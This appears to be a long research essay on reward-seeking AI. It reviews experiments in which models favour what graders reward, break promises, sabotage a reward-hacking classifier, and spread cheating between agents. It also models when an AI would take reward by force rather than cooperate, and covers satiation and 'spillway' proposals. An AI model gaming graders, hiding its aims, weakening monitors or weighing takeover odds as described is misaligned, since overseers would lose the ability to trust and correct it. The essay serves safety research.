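The Fable 5 result shows that the model used information about the grader to earn reward, so a habit unrelated to the grader can't fully explain its behavior. But a model trying to finish its tasks could use the same information. A misunderstanding is very unlikely in the Mythos case, because the model expected people to object. It gave up some of its score to look less suspicious. A reward-seeker might do this to avoid a penalty, but a schemer might also do it to avoid being discovered.

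### An experiment that changes what the model believes

Turner's definition suggests a direct test in which a model must choose between the task and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where someone asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray piece of data next to the request indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, but across their tests of this general kind, two versions of o3 did what the grader rewarded 39–42% of the time.

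Simply showing a model what the grader wants has a serious weakness as a test of reward-seeking, because the model may realize it is being tested. GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different things in one task, took this for a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. Another model reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users, so it looked loyal to users while aiming to please a grader.

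A better experiment would change what the model believes its grader rewards without mentioning the grader in the task. The rewarded behavior should have no effect on whether the task gets done, so that a desire to finish can't explain it. Training shouldn't already have linked that behavior to the task, so that habit can't explain it either. The model should also believe that its users or developers want the opposite, so that it can't be following the grader as a guide to what they want.

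Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a very similar experiment. They used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and papers about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in Python code while users prefer single ones (Python accepts both). They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The documents described what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

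If f is the use of double quotation marks, the basic measure is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the share of a copy's answers that use double quotation marks. If the first copy used them 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. One with a fixed habit would have a gap of about zero.

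The researchers used two parties with conflicting preferences because a simpler version of the experiment had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. It was less reliable for the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where that version still leaned slightly toward the grader.

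They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same stretch of training that the metagaming study examined. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the documents set it against the user, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

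A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A similar contrast appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

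The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So the documents that praised finishing the task changed little, and most of the effect came from those in which the grader rewarded honesty. After seeing the latter, the model kept its promise even though, according to the same documents, its developers' leadership preferred that it finish the task. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A desire to finish can't explain the difference between the two copies, because both faced the same task, and neither can a fixed habit of using the forbidden tool.

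Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. In one published transcript, the model recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. It might then have treated the grader's preference as its best guess about what makes good code. If coding tasks generally make the model think of the grader more than the leadership, swapping the preferences wouldn't remove this problem. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions of o3 had simply become better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and concluded that this doesn't adequately explain the trend.

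A reader discussing the study by Højmark and colleagues suggested that safety training might have made o3 side with OpenAI's leadership, and that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to care about. The same reader noted that gpt-oss-120b, which had been through safety training, also leaned toward the grader. On one choice of coding style, it favored the grader by an average of 33 percentage points.

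That gap rose to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing test files during training by Redwood Research. In a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, the increase suggests that the models had learned something broader than that specific trick. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

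These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue what its grader rewards, rather than just try to finish the task or repeat a habit. They cover one training run of one OpenAI model, before its safety training, and use mostly short programming tasks. The extra training on fake documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

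The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that honest tests could help, since a reward-seeker should accept the reward on offer and an AI that wants to keep its influence should refuse it. A model that adopts its grader's preferred style of quotation marks might also have no interest in overwriting its own score.

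## Whether the AI would care about reward beyond the current episode

The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that training can make a model pursue what its grader rewards, but they don't show whether the model cares about reward beyond the current episode. Suppose the coding model notices a flaw in the tests that any copy of it could exploit. It would earn 1 unit of reward for reporting the flaw, but if nobody fixes it, each of the next 1,000 copies will earn an extra 0.1. An on-episode reward-seeker reports the flaw because it doesn't care about the 100 units that other copies would lose. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that cares about those copies' reward doesn't report it.

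The beyond-episode reward-seeker also has a reason to stop developers from replacing it or changing how they score its work. One entry in a database wouldn't satisfy it, because it would want assurance about all the later entries. It might decline the reward in an honest test, because developers who saw it take the reward could withdraw the model and cut off its future reward. Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen, who analyzed this question in 2026, consider such an AI essentially a schemer. Most of Carlsmith and Mallen's reasons for comfort apply only if the AI doesn't care about later episodes.

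### What a model counts as itself

Many sessions run on the same weights, so a model that wants "my reward" could want reward for this session, for every session that uses its weights, or for every model with its name. Woodruff and Mallen think the wider meanings may come first. Models learn from text that refers to an AI by name, as a single individual. Developers may strengthen this idea by training the model to have a consistent character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, is meant to provide "a stable foundation of identity" through limits on behavior that all copies share. If most reinforcement learning comes after this training, a model may already regard the other copies as itself when it starts to think about reward.

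Another, more general reason to expect an AI to care about what happens after the episode is that goals may not come with time limits, as Carlsmith points out in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem might still care whether somebody solves it in the sixth minute.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was skeptical that a model would want reward for its own sake over the long term. In an online discussion of Cotra's and Cohen's arguments, he said that the idea of maximizing reward doesn't extend naturally to large scales the way the idea of making money does. He thought a model might come to want reward on its current episode, or might acquire some other long-term goal and pursue reward as a means to it.

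There is little evidence about how models think of themselves. Woodruff and Mallen mention that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which would make sense if it partly identified with that conversation. They also suspect that a model's idea of itself is easy to change, in which case later training could matter more than what the model believed at the start.

### When training penalizes wider aims

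Training penalizes a model for caring about what happens after the episode only when that concern leads it to give up reward during the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a math problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter would earn a low score, so training would discourage writing it.

Developers can create such choices on purpose. For example, they could offer a model that wants gold coins the chance to give up some now for more later, and penalize it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to work better before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might refuse the trade just to avoid being changed.

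According to Woodruff and Mallen, a beyond-episode reward-seeker would have to choose between reward in the current episode and reward in others whenever one training episode can affect another. For example, a model might be asked whether it cheated and be rewarded separately for its answer. If it wants future copies to keep using a trick, it has a reason to hide the trick, but doing so would lower its score on that answer. When several copies work on the same program and are rewarded separately for their own parts, a copy that helps another has less time for its own part. A model might also tamper with a grader or leave hints to help later episodes, but even if this worked, it would take time and a monitor might penalize the model.

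Woodruff and Mallen say that episodes mostly don't interact in current training. If every episode is isolated, a model that wants reward for all its copies earns as much as one that wants reward only for itself, so the wider aim can survive training even if the model doesn't try to hide it. They expect interactions to become more common, partly because developers want AIs that can work together on software.

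Whether episodes are isolated can depend on parts of the process that developers don't think of as training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave a simple program two random numbers to predict. Both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training produced programs that ignored this later benefit.

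The researchers then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This could make the learners exploit the later benefit, because they were compared after it had arrived. In the simplest tests, the researchers fixed this by repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment before its investment could pay off. The fix did not work well in a simulation of a content recommendation system.

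Language model developers also compare models and keep the ones they prefer. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* describes a simplified case in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, then keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. Carlsmith notes that this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from weight updates.

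### Hiding a wider aim in order to keep it

An AI that seeks reward beyond the current episode could act during training as if it cared only about reward within the episode, so that training wouldn't change its longer-term goal. Researchers call this goal-guarding. The model would have to understand what training penalizes, plan how to avoid it, and follow the plan reliably.

Woodruff and Mallen think a reward-seeker would find it harder than other schemers to keep a long-term aim through training. An AI that wants paperclips can't make many during training, so it has little to lose by waiting. A model that wants reward for all its copies can get some right away, for example by covering for another copy's cheating. But each time it does this, it loses reward on its own episode, so training pushes against caring about the other copies' reward. A model might also care about other copies' reward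 only in the near future, which would give it no reason to protect its aims for later.

Training might turn a beyond-episode reward-seeker into an on-episode one before the model learns to hide its aim. The two want the same thing for different sets of episodes, so a small change in what the model counts as itself might be enough. But if the change is that easy, an on-episode reward-seeker could also become a beyond-episode one. Carlsmith is less sure that small changes to a model can greatly lengthen its horizon. He doubts that a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future could make him care mainly about the distant future. The comparison is weaker for a reward-seeker, which would keep the same goal and apply it to more episodes.

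Reward-seekers have one advantage in hiding their aims, since they already study how people oversee them. Developers may also accidentally favor models that hide their aims if they replace models that reveal theirs in honest tests.

Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give these chances for reward-seekers deployed in the near future:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Chance |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the current episode | 55% |
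| Cares about other episodes and hides this to protect its aims | 25% |
| Cares about other episodes and doesn't hide it | 20% |

They think a reward-seeking AI is more likely to care only about reward in the current episode, because they expect near-future models to be bad at protecting their goals from training and to have ideas of themselves that training can easily change. They also expect at least some interaction between training episodes. Another reason is that Claude Opus 4.6 shows signs of partly identifying with a single conversation.

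These figures are personal judgments, conditional on the AI being a reward-seeker. Together they imply a 45% chance that it would care about reward in other episodes. An AI of the 20% kind should be easier to catch, because it would sometimes cover for other copies even when this lowered its own score. An AI of the 25% kind is more likely to pass developers' tests.

### How long one episode could become

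An on-episode reward-seeker may still have a long time to plan. If developers reward the coding model after each bug, its episode might last ten minutes. But if they have it maintain a product for three months and reward it only once, at the end, the whole three months is one episode, which is long enough for a takeover that needs two months.

Developers might also keep training a model on its real work after they deploy it, which researchers call online training. Whether this lengthens the episode depends on how they assign reward. If many copies work on a product and each is rewarded separately for its part, each copy still has its own episode. Woodruff and Mallen think this kind of training might reinforce aims that are limited to the current episode. But if the developers reward all the copies for a shared result, such as the product's profits, the copies' work becomes one long episode.

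It also matters how long the model thinks its episode is. Redwood Research treats this as a key question for an AI that has the ability and access to do serious damage. An AI might misjudge the length because, as Carlsmith observes, it may not measure time by the calendar. The coding model could learn to care about whatever happens within 400 commands, which might take ten minutes in training. In a company where it has to wait for people to answer its messages, the same 400 commands could take several weeks, so it would plan weeks ahead without any change in what it wanted.

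### What a reward-seeker does when nobody gives a reward

Developers don't score most of what a deployed model does, so it isn't obvious what a reward-seeker would aim for in unscored work. As Højmark and colleagues note, the grader's approval is undefined when there is no grader. They also suggest that one model might seek reward in some settings and not others. For example, it might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat but think about graders in a coding task that resembles its training.

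Ngo saw this as a reason to doubt that a model would seek reward in general. He argued that such a model's main priority in an unscored session would be to persuade people to add the session to its training data, which they would probably notice. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that training would instead favor a model that acts to get a high reward *if* developers use the session for training, and that ignores its own effect on whether they do.

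Ngo answered with a case in which developers credibly tell a model that they will train on a session only if the model behaves very badly. Suppose good behavior would earn a reward of 1 but has only a 1% chance of being used for training, while bad behavior would earn 0.4 and is certain to be used. A model that weights each reward by the chance of getting it has an expected reward of 0.01 for behaving well and 0.4 for behaving badly, so it misbehaves. A model of the kind Christiano describes compares 1 with 0.4 and behaves well. If a model did misbehave, developers would train on the session with a low reward, which would push the model toward the kind Christiano describes.

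Ngo's model also depends on where the reward scale starts, which he called arbitrary. If developers subtract 1 from every reward, good behavior has an expected value of 0 and bad behavior −0.6, so the same model behaves well. Training that subtracts the average reward as a baseline makes the same updates on either scale, so it does not train a model to treat the two scales differently. This supports Christiano's account.

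Christiano's answer works best when a session could plausibly have been part of training. Another participant asked what reward would mean to an AI that had copied itself to a distant server just before its original lab blew up. Christiano agreed that reward could be ambiguous in that case, but thought it had a clear meaning in typical use. Cotra likewise expected developers to keep training models on their deployed work, so she wasn't convinced by the objection that there would be no reward.

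Redwood Research considers an AI with strong evidence that nobody will ever score its work. It might still act as if it were in training, just in case, or fall back on other drives. It might also start to reflect on what it wants, and Mallen thinks the outcome would be hard to predict.

### How short-term aims could become long-term ones

Carlsmith describes how reflection could lengthen a model's time horizon. Training might leave a model with a mixture of habits and impulses related to collecting gold coins. If the model later tried to make sense of them, it might decide that it really wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after thinking about ethics, and a reward-seeker might similarly decide that the boundary between its episode and the next is arbitrary.

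Carlsmith doesn't think this evidence from people should count for much. Many people never reflect in this way and still do difficult work, and others reflect and choose to focus on the near future. He worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom care about the very long term, may assume too easily that any rational mind would agree with them.

Mallen suggests other ways a deployed model could acquire a long-term aim. Developers might give it a very ambitious task that seems to call for large effects on the world. Or the model might hide a mistake, then hide the cover-up, until it had a lot to lose from discovery. The change could also be a rare accident. If it happened in one session out of a million, a test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 99% chance of missing it, but a company that ran a million sessions a day would have about one case every day.

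A single copy that came to care about reward beyond its current episode could matter if that aim spread to other copies. A copy that cares only about its current score has little reason to make others share its aims, but one with a long-term goal would benefit from having more copies work toward it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes one route, long-term memory, which lets a model write notes that later sessions read. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds shared code and the internet. Mallen gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. That trait spread during deployment, though it wasn't a long-term plan.

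A copy could also spread its aim deliberately. It might get unmonitored access to the company's computers, then alter the instructions or memory files that other copies read. Mallen thinks this is still quite unlikely for current models, because they are unreliable, poor at long-term planning and not very stealthy. But Mallen expects these obstacles to weaken, and thinks this could become possible before models can hide a long-term aim throughout training and testing.

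There is also reason to think long-term aims would rarely first appear in deployment. The Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures* argues that the process that determines which written memories survive probably applies less selection pressure than reinforcement learning. So if long-term aims are simple and easy to find, they should probably have appeared in training already. This argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent such aims during training but did nothing about them afterward.

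Mallen recommends that developers keep checking a model's aims throughout its deployment and limit how much its copies communicate in ways people can't read. Researchers could also test whether a rare aim can spread. A team playing the part of a misaligned AI would control a small, perhaps random, share of a model's actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere in the company.

### What models do after learning to cheat

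A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 may include a case of a model acting for the sake of later episodes. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments where they could cheat. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research (Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

In one transcript, a model had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model instead reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious. Nobody was going to use the classifier on that session, so weakening it couldn't raise the model's current score, but it might have helped later copies of the model cheat without being caught.

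Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence that reward-hacking models care about reward beyond the episode. The researchers had built the model to reward-hack, although they borrowed environments from Anthropic's real training. The model might also have sabotaged the classifier for reasons unrelated to reward. For example, learning to cheat might have taught it to act like a wrongdoer in general.

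Jose and Stastny's own experiments make this second explanation more plausible. They trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and told it about ways to cheat. After it had learned to cheat, they measured its behavior in automated audits and in two invented scenarios where misconduct would benefit it later. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the model's role.

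In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on the combined measure, while those that never learned to cheat did not. But when the training instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, models still learned to cheat and afterward scored about the same as models that hadn't. The wider misbehavior therefore seems to depend on whether a model regards its cheating as wrong. A simple desire for more reward across episodes wouldn't obviously depend on this. The result may not hold for every model, since another team that tried to reproduce the findings saw no measurable benefit from such instructions.

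Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 fake documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke more favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs) than it did without the documents (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs). What a model says about reward may therefore not reliably predict the aims it will have after more training.

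### Cheating that spreads between agents

If copies of a model wanted reward for one another, they might share their tricks for getting it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful work and later through messages between agents. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, which suggests they cared more about their own results than the group's. Other agents objected to the cheating, so the agents did not all protect one another.

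*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that began with one planted cheater and had no labels showing which work the system had accepted. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all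 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents didn't need to care about one another's reward. Copying a cheat helped only the agent that copied it, and the software automatically put each agent's work in the record. Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat showed agents what they were allowed to do or showed them a method that worked. In support of the first explanation, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen an example, after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was left out. An agent that wanted its current work accepted might react to the sentence in the same way.

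The experiments also tested whether the habit of cheating would last. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that saw an empty record on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Written notes therefore did little to pass the habit on, which is some evidence against easy drift through memory. But the first agents had no stated reason to recruit their successors, and an agent with a long-term goal might write its notes for that purpose.

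## When taking reward by force beats being given it

Cohen expects a very capable reward maximizer to seize control of its reward, while Carlsmith and Mallen expect a short-sighted reward-seeker to settle for the reward people give it. Both predictions could be right about different AIs.

### Comparing force with payment

Let the AI's best possible outcome be worth 1, and let getting caught in a failed attempt be worth 0. If an attempt to take the reward by force succeeds with probability p, it is worth p on average. If the AI cooperates, developers promise it something worth S on the same scale. The AI believes with probability q that they will keep their word, and it gets nothing if they don't, so cooperation is worth q times S. The AI prefers force when

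p > qS

Suppose the developers' offer is worth 0.99 to the AI, and it is 90% sure they will deliver. Cooperation is then worth about 0.89, so the AI prefers force only if it thinks force has more than an 89% chance of success. If the offer is worth only 0.5, a chance above 45% is enough.

The offer can also be the ordinary reward for a task. When the coding model fixes bugs, S is the reward it expects from honest work, so its threshold for using force is lowest on the bugs it is unlikely to fix.

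Force can mean anything from editing a script to a takeover, and the chance of success differs for each. The coding model might estimate a 95% chance of altering its grading script without getting caught, but only a 1% chance of taking over the company's computers. If it uses force only when the chance of success is above 89%, it would alter the script but not attempt the takeover. So an offer that easily deters a takeover may not deter small-scale tampering.

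### How the AI's horizon changes the comparison

The value of cooperation also depends on how long the AI needs it to last. Suppose each episode carries a 0.1% chance that developers permanently stop rewarding cooperation, perhaps because they replace the model or change their minds. An on-episode reward-seeker values cooperation at 0.999 of the maximum. An AI that cares equally about 10,000 episodes expects the rewards to last only about 1,000 of them, so it values cooperation at about 0.10. The table gives values for other horizons and for developers who are 100 times as reliable. All these numbers are illustrative.

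| Episodes the AI cares about | Value of cooperation with a 0.1% risk per episode | With a 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

If a successful takeover would secure full reward for every episode, these values are also the thresholds for p, the chance that a takeover succeeds. With a 0.1% risk, an AI that cared about 10,000 episodes would use force if p were above 10%, while an AI that cared about only one would need p to be above 99.9%. At 50%, only the first would use force. Below 10%, it would cooperate too, but perhaps only until its chances improved.

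Cohen's agent has a long horizon and enough power to win, and it keeps pursuing even tiny gains in security. Carlsmith and Mallen mostly discuss AIs with short horizons and a real chance of failure. The two sides therefore agree that an AI has reason to attack if it is almost certain to win, and no reason to attack yet if it has no chance. Between these extremes, whether attacking is worthwhile depends on the AI's horizon and how far it trusts people to keep providing its reward. The second column of figures shows that very reliable developers could make cooperation attractive even to an AI that cares about 10,000 episodes.

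### Paying an AI unless it gets caught

Developers can make force less attractive by improving their security, which lowers p. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes that they also raise S through satiation, and explains how. Mallen compares an AI's easily satisfied wants to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would steal food if they had no other way to eat, so most societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing.

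The developers first have to find out how much reward to offer. They might take a typical bug for the coding model to fix, and choose a neutral outcome for getting caught, such as no reward or the average reward from recent training. They then truthfully offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble gives the model a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among the things the developers can easily provide, and otherwise the neutral outcome. The developers adjust the guaranteed reward until the model is about equally willing to take either option. That reward is then worth about 0.99 to the model, on a scale where the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the gamble's prize is worth 1.

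Developers repeat this for other kinds of task, since a model might want one thing in a chat and another while coding. Once they can predict the right payment for a task, they pay it without running the experiment each time. A cheaply satisfied model should then cooperate unless its chance of succeeding by force is more than 0.99 times its confidence that developers will pay.

An AI that wants its weights to be updated using a high reward is slightly harder to satisfy than one that just wants a high score, because developers have to run a training update, but they can run it on a copy that they never deploy. Some similar-sounding desires are hard to satisfy, such as wanting influence over the model that developers do deploy, or wanting reward only as a means to long-term power.

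The experiment also assumes that the AI wants something separate for each task. If it wanted developers to store its weights permanently, they couldn't honestly test a series of different offers, because in the end they would either store the weights or not. They would have to ask the AI what it wanted, or pose hypothetical choices.

### Cotra's story with a paid Alex

In Cotra's account, each round of catching and retraining Alex makes it better at avoiding detection, until it is confident enough to take over. Mallen thinks the cycle might have stopped if Magma had given Alex the reward it wanted.

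In Mallen's retelling, the developers ask Alex what it wants and check its answers with experiments. Alex answers honestly because it expects them to provide what it asks for. The developers learn that Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. It wants them to calculate a weight update with a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether they deploy the updated model. So at the end of each task they calculate this update and set the result aside, unless they have caught Alex undermining their control. They also give a small bonus for good work.

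Mallen's arrangement keeps Alex's reward separate from the training that shapes the deployed model, so people can give Alex the maximum reward all the time, which Cotra had thought impossible. Alex would also prefer a takeover only if it were much more likely to succeed. If Magma's ordinary rewards were worth 0.5 to Alex and it was 90% sure of getting them, it would prefer a takeover with more than a 45% chance of success. If the reward were worth 0.99 instead, the chance would have to be above 89%. Magma might use the extra time this gives it to get Alex's help in making later AIs safe.

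Mallen admits that a real AI is unlikely to want something this specific. The retelling also assumes that Alex mainly wants things that are easy to provide, whereas Cotra thought it might want almost anything. If Alex wanted lasting freedom from Magma's control, weight updates wouldn't satisfy it.

### The trial with Claude Opus 4.6

Mallen tried a version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 through its chat interface, giving the model a draft of the proposal and asking it a question about the Stamp Act of 1765, a British tax on the American colonies. As payment for answering, the model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 if it did a good job, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

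In the first attempt, Mallen was willing to spend up to $50 on the second option. That was a mistake, because a 90% chance of something that cost $50 was no better than a guaranteed $50 for charity. Claude said it didn't think it had preferences of the kind the document described, and chose the donation. Mallen raised the limit to $60 for the second attempt. Claude declined to choose, saying that naming a charity would only imitate what a helpful AI would say. Mallen donated the $55 from the first attempt.

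The trial shows very little about what Claude wants. It had only two samples, one with badly designed options, and it offered money and praise instead of a score on a real task. Claude had also just read an explanation of what the experiment was looking for. In a summary of its reasoning from the second attempt, Claude denied being "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen takes this as a sign that Claude may have thought such a desire was unwelcome. A model that had the desire but thought it unwelcome might hide it, and its answer could be the same as that of a model without the desire.

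### Objections to satiation

The most serious objection is that an AI might also want something developers can't easily provide. Mallen compares this to a government whose well-fed opponents have more time and energy to organize a rebellion. If an AI cares 90% about its reward and 10% about long-term power, satisfying its desire for reward could leave the desire for power to determine most of its choices.

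The AI would still have its payment to lose. If a takeover would satisfy both desires, while cooperation would satisfy only the desire for reward, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.891, or about 0.80. The AI would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about 80%, instead of 89%. It might also sabotage safety research in ways that nobody was likely to notice, because this would barely risk the payment. Mallen replies that developers already look for ambitious aims. Developers might still pay an AI whose help with safety they badly needed, if this made it cheat less on that work.

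An AI could also attempt a takeover because it overestimates its chances. An AI that requires an 89% chance of success would still try if it believed its chance was 95%, even if the true chance was 20%. Mallen thinks overconfidence may be common in today's models, which often take on problems too large for them to finish reliably in one attempt. The experiment with gambles might miss this, because an AI that chooses sensibly when given the odds might still misjudge its own abilities.

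Distrust lowers the chance of winning at which the AI would try to take reward by force. If it thinks developers are only 50% likely to keep their promise, a promised reward worth 0.99 deters it only while its chance of winning is below about 50%. The AI has good reason to doubt them, since developers control most of what it sees and could have trained it to believe almost anything. It might also suspect that they will stop giving it reward once they no longer need its trust. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty and set up arrangements that make it harder for them to break their word. Training may also remove extreme distrust, because an AI that believed nothing it read would do poor work.

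Commenters on Mallen's draft disagreed most about the objection that an AI given the reward it wants would be less useful. Some could hardly imagine why it would be, while others thought it almost certain. Suppose the coding model has failed the same tests ten times. Its desire for reward might keep it working, and without that desire it might stop early. Mallen replies that a pure reward-seeker should still work just as hard for the last 1% of its reward. If giving an AI the reward it wants does make it lazy, that suggests its desire for reward doesn't control its behavior consistently enough to drive a competent takeover.

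Giving an AI full reward could even improve work that people can't easily check. Mallen gives the example of a hungry dog that obeys its trainer for food but may ignore the trainer when it is out of sight and finds food on the ground. An AI that wants reward is in a similar position when nobody can judge the quality of its safety research. If it also wants to help, fully rewarding it could let that desire guide the work. In that case, Mallen would consider dropping the bonus so that the AI doesn't have to think about how people will grade it.

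Developers could test how much less effort the AI makes when they give it this reward and try to restore that effort with a little training, but the AI might then get used to the reward. Before this training, the AI might lose 50 times as much by getting caught as it could gain from a takeover. If the training teaches it to work hard for small bonuses, it may come to care more about small gains, and the same reward would deter it less from a takeover. Developers could measure its preferences again and adjust the reward, but that wouldn't help if no reward they could easily provide would satisfy it.

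### Why payment stops working on a very powerful AI

The reward people offer can't be worth more than 1, so it can't raise the threshold above q. An AI that is 95% sure that people will keep giving it reward and 99% sure that it can win will prefer force, even if they offer everything it wants. Mallen concedes that satiation therefore can't keep vastly superhuman AIs under control. It can only extend the period in which AIs prefer to cooperate.

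An AI's trust in people might also fall just as its power grows. Redwood Research points out that people are unpredictable and would be living through an upheaval in the balance of power. An AI that cared about the long term might doubt that people would still respect its interests after building more powerful successors. Mallen shares some of the skepticism that an on-episode reward-seeker would want to take over the world, but having a small aim doesn't give the AI a reason to choose a less reliable way of getting reward.

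Satisfying AIs during the earlier period also deprives developers of natural examples of misbehavior, which they could have studied or used to persuade others of the danger. Developers might also become overconfident if satisfying the AIs seemed to explain away every worrying incident. Mallen considers the loss of examples significant but doesn't want developers to accept more danger now to collect them.

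### Training for a motive that developers can satisfy

Satiation works only if the AI wants something easy to provide. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Woodruff and Mallen propose that developers deliberately try to train such a desire into the AI. A spillway is a channel that lets excess water pass a dam safely. Similarly, when flawed tests reward cheating, Woodruff and Mallen want training to strengthen a harmless desire for a good score instead of a desire for power or a habit of wrongdoing.

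The developers would teach the model about this desire before reinforcement learning begins, for example with documents that describe the desire. The model should want a good score only on its current task, and it should believe what developers tell it about how they will score its work. They would let it pursue the score during training, then tell it after deployment that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it does nothing dangerous. The coding model could then admit that it had failed to fix a bug, because it would have nothing to gain by fooling the tests.

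Woodruff and Mallen don't want the model to care about a number stored in the reward channel. They compare the model they want to a student who wants good grades but would still be proud of an excellent essay if the teacher wrote down the wrong mark. Such a model would have no reason to overwrite its score in a database. Developers could also satisfy it just by making a promise, so q would depend on how much it trusted them.

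A model that cheats purely from habit wouldn't respond to such a promise. Woodruff and Mallen hope that making one desire responsible for most of the cheating will leave fewer such habits. For the plan to work, the model's wish to help people must also partly survive training, or the model will have no good motive to guide it once it has its score. They warn that the desire might displace that wish, make the model cheat more often, or make it better at planning deception than a model with various habits. They would prefer a model with no such desire, and propose the plan as a backup in case other methods fail.

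### An early test of a spillway motivation

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports an experiment on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave it programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could never pass every test. Because they also showed the model the tests, it could get the reward by writing the expected answers directly into its code.

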